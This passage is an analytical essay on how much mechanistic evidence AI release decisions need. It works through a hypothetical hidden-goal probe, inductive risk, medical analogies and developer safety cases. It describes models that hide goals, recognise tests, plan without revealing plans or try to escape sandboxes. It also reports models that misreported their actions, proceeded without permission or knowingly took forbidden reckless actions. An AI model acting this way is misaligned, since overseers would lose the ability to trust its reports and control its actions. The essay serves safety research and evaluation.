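or about 5.8%, five times as high.

Knowing the missing mechanism could affect the calculation only by changing how confident researchers are that the 90% figure applies to a model they didn't include. They got the figure by counting, so knowing the mechanism wouldn't change it.

The company can't get the chance of a hidden goal below one in 19 (about 5.3%) by running the probe more times. If the probe works on this model, many independent runs that detect nothing would almost rule out a hidden goal, but if it doesn't work, they provide no evidence about one.

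The same doubt weakens an alarm much less. If the probe were certain to transfer, an alarm would raise the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 91%. With an even chance that the probe doesn't transfer, an alarm would still raise the chance to 83%, assuming the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. If a probe that failed to transfer instead fired at random on 30% of models, an alarm would raise the chance only to 30%, but the company would still have good reason to investigate.

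### Aspirin, aflatoxin and irregular heartbeats

Doctors face a similar problem when they prescribe a drug to patients unlike those in the trial, and philosophers of medicine have long argued about whether mechanisms help. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that a treatment causes an effect, scientists normally need to show both that outcomes differ when people get the treatment and that some mechanism could produce the difference. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A difference in outcomes may come from some other difference between the patients, and a real mechanism may have no overall effect because another one cancels it.

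This thesis concerns what it takes to establish a cause, but people often have to act before they can establish one. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his explanation, partly because it didn't fit the medicine of the time. They could reasonably have doubted the explanation and washed their hands anyway, since washing takes almost no effort.

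Alex John London defends unexplained methods more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. London argues that medical theories are often so uncertain that careful measurement of results is at least as good a guide. He would therefore check whether a diagnostic system is accurate for a specific use before asking if anyone can explain it.

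The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a strong argument for measuring results. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists reasoned that drugs that suppress the extra beats should save lives, so they prescribed them widely. The trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, and enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but apparently they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

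A developer who subtracts a direction from a model's activations, and checks only that the model talks less about deceiving people, is like the cardiologists before the trial. The change may have had the intended effect on this intermediate step but made the outcome worse. Russo and Williamson can accept the cardiologists' case, because the cardiologists had evidence of a mechanism but not of an effect on deaths.

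London's argument is most convincing when new cases resemble the ones researchers measured. Oh and Jin would trust a system's record of reliability only for the population on which it was validated. Aspirin tablets stay the same for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months, and some users, unlike patients, search for ways around the safeguards. Even with lithium, whose toxic dose is close to its useful one, doctors make up for not knowing how it works by testing patients' blood regularly.

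In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel explains how knowing a mechanism can help with new cases. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, and researchers can't feed it to people to find out which animal is the better guide to humans. Steel calls the general difficulty the extrapolator's circle. We study a substitute because we can't fully study the target, but to know that the substitute is a good guide, we seem to need the facts about the target that we lack.

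His solution is to learn the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the steps at which the species are likely to differ. For aflatoxin, these are the steps in which the liver turns the poison into a more reactive substance and then disposes of that substance. Mice dispose of it much more effectively than rats do, and humans are more like rats. Researchers can establish this similarity without a complete account of liver cancer in any species.

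The company with the probe could do something similar. Suppose it learned that older models with hidden goals compare each request with the goal before planning an answer, and that the probe detects the result of this comparison. Without having to explain the rest of the network, the company could then check whether the new model makes the same comparison and whether changing the result changes the plan.

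It could also reduce the doubt without learning any mechanism, by planting hidden goals in copies of the new model and testing whether the probe fires. If it does, that is good evidence that the probe works on the new network, though a planted goal may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Knowing the mechanism would help show whether that difference matters.

Some philosophers of neuroscience, the new mechanists, would set a higher standard. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* describes their view that a model explains a mental capacity only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the underlying mechanism and its mathematics to causal relations among those parts. Egan replies that an account of which mathematical function a system computes can explain the capacity before anyone knows how the brain computes it.

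One of her examples is a theory of how people see the shape of a moving object. According to the theory, the visual system takes three views of four points on the object and calculates the only rigid shape that fits them. This works because most of the objects people look at are rigid. The theory leaves out neurons, but we can still use it to predict that the visual system will have trouble with an object that bends as it moves. A high-level theory can therefore help us extrapolate if it specifies what the system computes and which facts about the world the computation relies on. "This model is honest" specifies neither, so a developer can't use it to work out where the model would stop being honest.

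### The cost of being wrong

The acceptable amount of doubt about transfer depends on what happens if the probe is wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more assurance that a drug is free of a lethal impurity than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

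To apply this to the release decision, let the benefit of releasing a harmless model be 1, let *L* be the loss from releasing one with a hidden goal, and let *p* be the chance that the model has a hidden goal. Releasing the model then has a higher expected value than waiting when 1 − *p* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < 1/(1 + *L*).

| Loss, if the benefit is 1 | Highest acceptable chance of a hidden goal | If the probe certainly transfers (1.1%) | If transfer is an even chance (5.8%) |
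|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release |
| 50 | 2.0% | Release | Wait |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Wait | Wait |

In the first row, the company can release the model without knowing the mechanism. In the second, it needs enough knowledge of the mechanism, or enough evidence from planted goals, to become about 91% confident that the probe transfers, up from 50%. In the last row, even certainty that the probe transfers isn't enough, because it misses a tenth of hidden goals. The company would need further evidence, or some way to reduce *L* by limiting the damage.

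In general, a safety decision needs only enough knowledge of the mechanism that the remaining doubt about transfer would not change the decision. Sometimes no such knowledge is needed, or other evidence can reduce the doubt instead. The calculation is crude, since people disagree about how to value catastrophes and no one can measure the chance of transfer precisely. But it shows which disagreements affect the decision. Two people who put the chance of transfer at 50% and 70%, for example, would make the same decision in every row of the table.

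Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, since they could report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas replied to this sort of objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing out that scientists take similar risks long before they reach a conclusion. For example, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides in a dioxin study counted different numbers of tumours because they had to decide how to classify borderline cases.

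Safety researchers have borderline cases too. They decide how high a probe's score must be to count as an alarm, and whether an attack that a model believed was simulated counts as a failure. These choices require them to weigh one kind of error against another before a manager sees a probability of 1.1%. So evaluators should report the choices along with their results, particularly if their employer gains from a release.

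### OpenAI's safety cases

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a form of argument with a history in safety-critical industries. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and asks for a clear, checkable argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe.

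On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. They apply only to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not to the model's later use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and that it acknowledges they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

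Some of the proposed evidence is behavioural, such as the alignment tests, backtesting and worst-case stress tests that thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Other evidence depends on high-level theories of the model, including the theory that its written reasoning reflects how it decides. Developers would track whether the model recognises tests and block further progress at set thresholds. They would also keep its written reasoning away from the automated graders that determine its rewards, so that training gives it less incentive to hide what it is doing.

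None of the guidelines in thezvi's list requires a mechanistic account of the network. The closest is the guideline to investigate root causes after an incident, but an investigator might stop at a badly designed reward without finding out what it changed inside the model. A developer can fix the reward without knowing more, but the fix doesn't show whether a habit the model has already learned will return in other situations.

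OpenAI can do without much knowledge of a model's mechanisms because its safety argument also covers the model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in sandboxes and has other strong models try to break out of the sandboxes. These measures limit the possible harm whether the model is honest or only behaves well when observed.

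Containment has weaknesses, but investigators can look for them without a theory of the model's goals. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system after training resumed. Containment also does less once companies and individuals are using a model for real work, because that work requires access to the world. OpenAI accordingly says that alignment matters more after release, and the missing account of mechanism matters more then too.

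A later OpenAI proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model. This is sensible because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. But a developer could meet the criteria with good scores on known misbehaviour and still not know whether the model can plan without revealing its plans. The score would need the same allowance for doubt about whether it transfers as the invented probe.

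OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra required much less knowledge of mechanism. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was less honest about which actions it had taken, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need to know whether a hidden goal or careless habits caused this behaviour, because either would be a reason not to release the model. If the model had passed the same behavioural tests, the results would have been weaker evidence for releasing it than the actual results were for withholding it.

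### Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Earlier in the summer, the company had rated Claude Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Anthropic changed the rating to low with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The evidence for the change was therefore behavioural and came from incidents that the company had not planned as tests of alignment.

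Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports the rating with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so a model with bad intentions would have trouble acting on them unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Others concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the chance that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would prevent a catastrophe.

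Anthropic supports the claim about pervasive misalignment in four ways:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training processes used for these models produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

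The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four claims that support it. Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they could fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such misalignment is 10% beforehand, and that each of the four pieces of evidence is four times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If they are independent, the chance falls to about 0.04%. If there is also a 20% chance that all four share a blind spot that makes them uninformative, the chance falls only to about 2.2%, roughly fifty times as high.

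Anthropic's four supports could share a blind spot of this kind. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of a new one are reassuring only if Anthropic can notice misalignment when it is present. In the report, the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The study of adversarial training processes may help, since researchers who deliberately produce a fault know there is something to find.

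Most of the evidence about the models themselves seems to be behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs. The audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 did better on it than any earlier model. Anthropic has also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. All this makes the tests harder to pass for the wrong reason, but a model that recognises them as tests could still pass.

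*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a general fault in research, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. The risk rating concerns catastrophe in real use but draws on an audit score that measures conduct in simulations. The extra claims about capabilities, training and safeguards are supposed to connect the two, and a reader who wants to challenge the rating should check whether they do before examining the score.

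Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. If this is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden probably won't be enough. The finding is a good reason to look for a different fix, but it doesn't explain why the model takes these actions anyway.

thezvi quotes two interpretations from Anthropic of the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated somewhat more with misuse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions, where it wouldn't suspect a test. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same check would protect it in real use as well. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about the released model. To decide between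 them, researchers would need to know what sets off the recognition when a real user asks for something harmful, and whether the refusal depends on it. That is a small piece of mechanism, and much more useful for this decision than a complete account of some unrelated task would be.

Some of Anthropic's tools come closer to revealing mechanisms. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another to produce a particular output. It also experimented with autoencoder features and with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. An attribution graph can show how a model reached one answer, but the claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely covers all of the model's behavior, so a collection of graphs could support only part of that claim.

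Outsiders can check the logic of such an argument more easily than its evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly lightweight review, done on behalf of METR and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, although the reviewers say that nothing was redacted and that they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who have only the report can ask whether four supports for a conclusion share an assumption, but they can't reread the transcripts to find out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect future reviews to have different terms.

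### Which decisions each kind of evidence can carry

The table applies the rule to the main decisions, on the assumption that each kind of evidence meets its own standards. For example, behavioural tests should cover the intended use, and internal findings should have held up in comparisons with null models and, if they are causal, in intervention experiments.

| Decision | Behavioural evidence | High-level internal evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
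|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold or restrict a model | Enough, if it reveals serious misbehaviour | Enough to delay and investigate | Not needed |
| Choose transcripts to review | Useful for finding visible misconduct | Enough, if nobody treats unflagged transcripts as safe | Not needed |
| Release a model whose failures people can notice and bear | Enough, if tests resemble real use and monitoring continues | Useful as a warning | Helpful when the model or its use changes |
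| Release a model whose hidden failure could be catastrophic | Not enough alone | Not enough alone, unless developers can show that it transfers | Can exclude particular rivals, but still needs outcome tests and containment |
| Repair a harmful behaviour | Shows whether the repair worked in the tested cases | Suggests what to change | Needed to expect the repair to hold where tests can't reach |

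Behavioural evidence alone can't justify the fourth decision, because clean tests can't exclude rare failures and a model that recognises tests may pass them all. A probe could in principle help with both problems, because it might detect the fault in a model that is behaving well. But if the probe detects nothing, the developer has to rely on that result as evidence that the fault is absent, and the calculation at the beginning shows how weak this evidence is when the probe may not transfer.

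A mechanistic explanation needs evidence of transfer as much as a probe does, because a circuit that explains refusals on a hundred prompts might not operate on the next hundred. Its advantage is that researchers may be able to identify the steps the behaviour depends on, and so know what to check when the model changes. If they can't identify those steps, the explanation is a more detailed description of the old cases, and the developer should give it no extra weight when deciding about new ones.

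A developer who can't obtain enough evidence of any kind can still release a weaker version, restrict who may use the model, require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, or keep the model in a sandbox. Each of these reduces the loss from a mistake, so the decision needs less evidence. A company might reasonably let a model with a 5.8% chance of a hidden goal summarise public documents under supervision, but refuse to let the same model manage the computers that train its successor.
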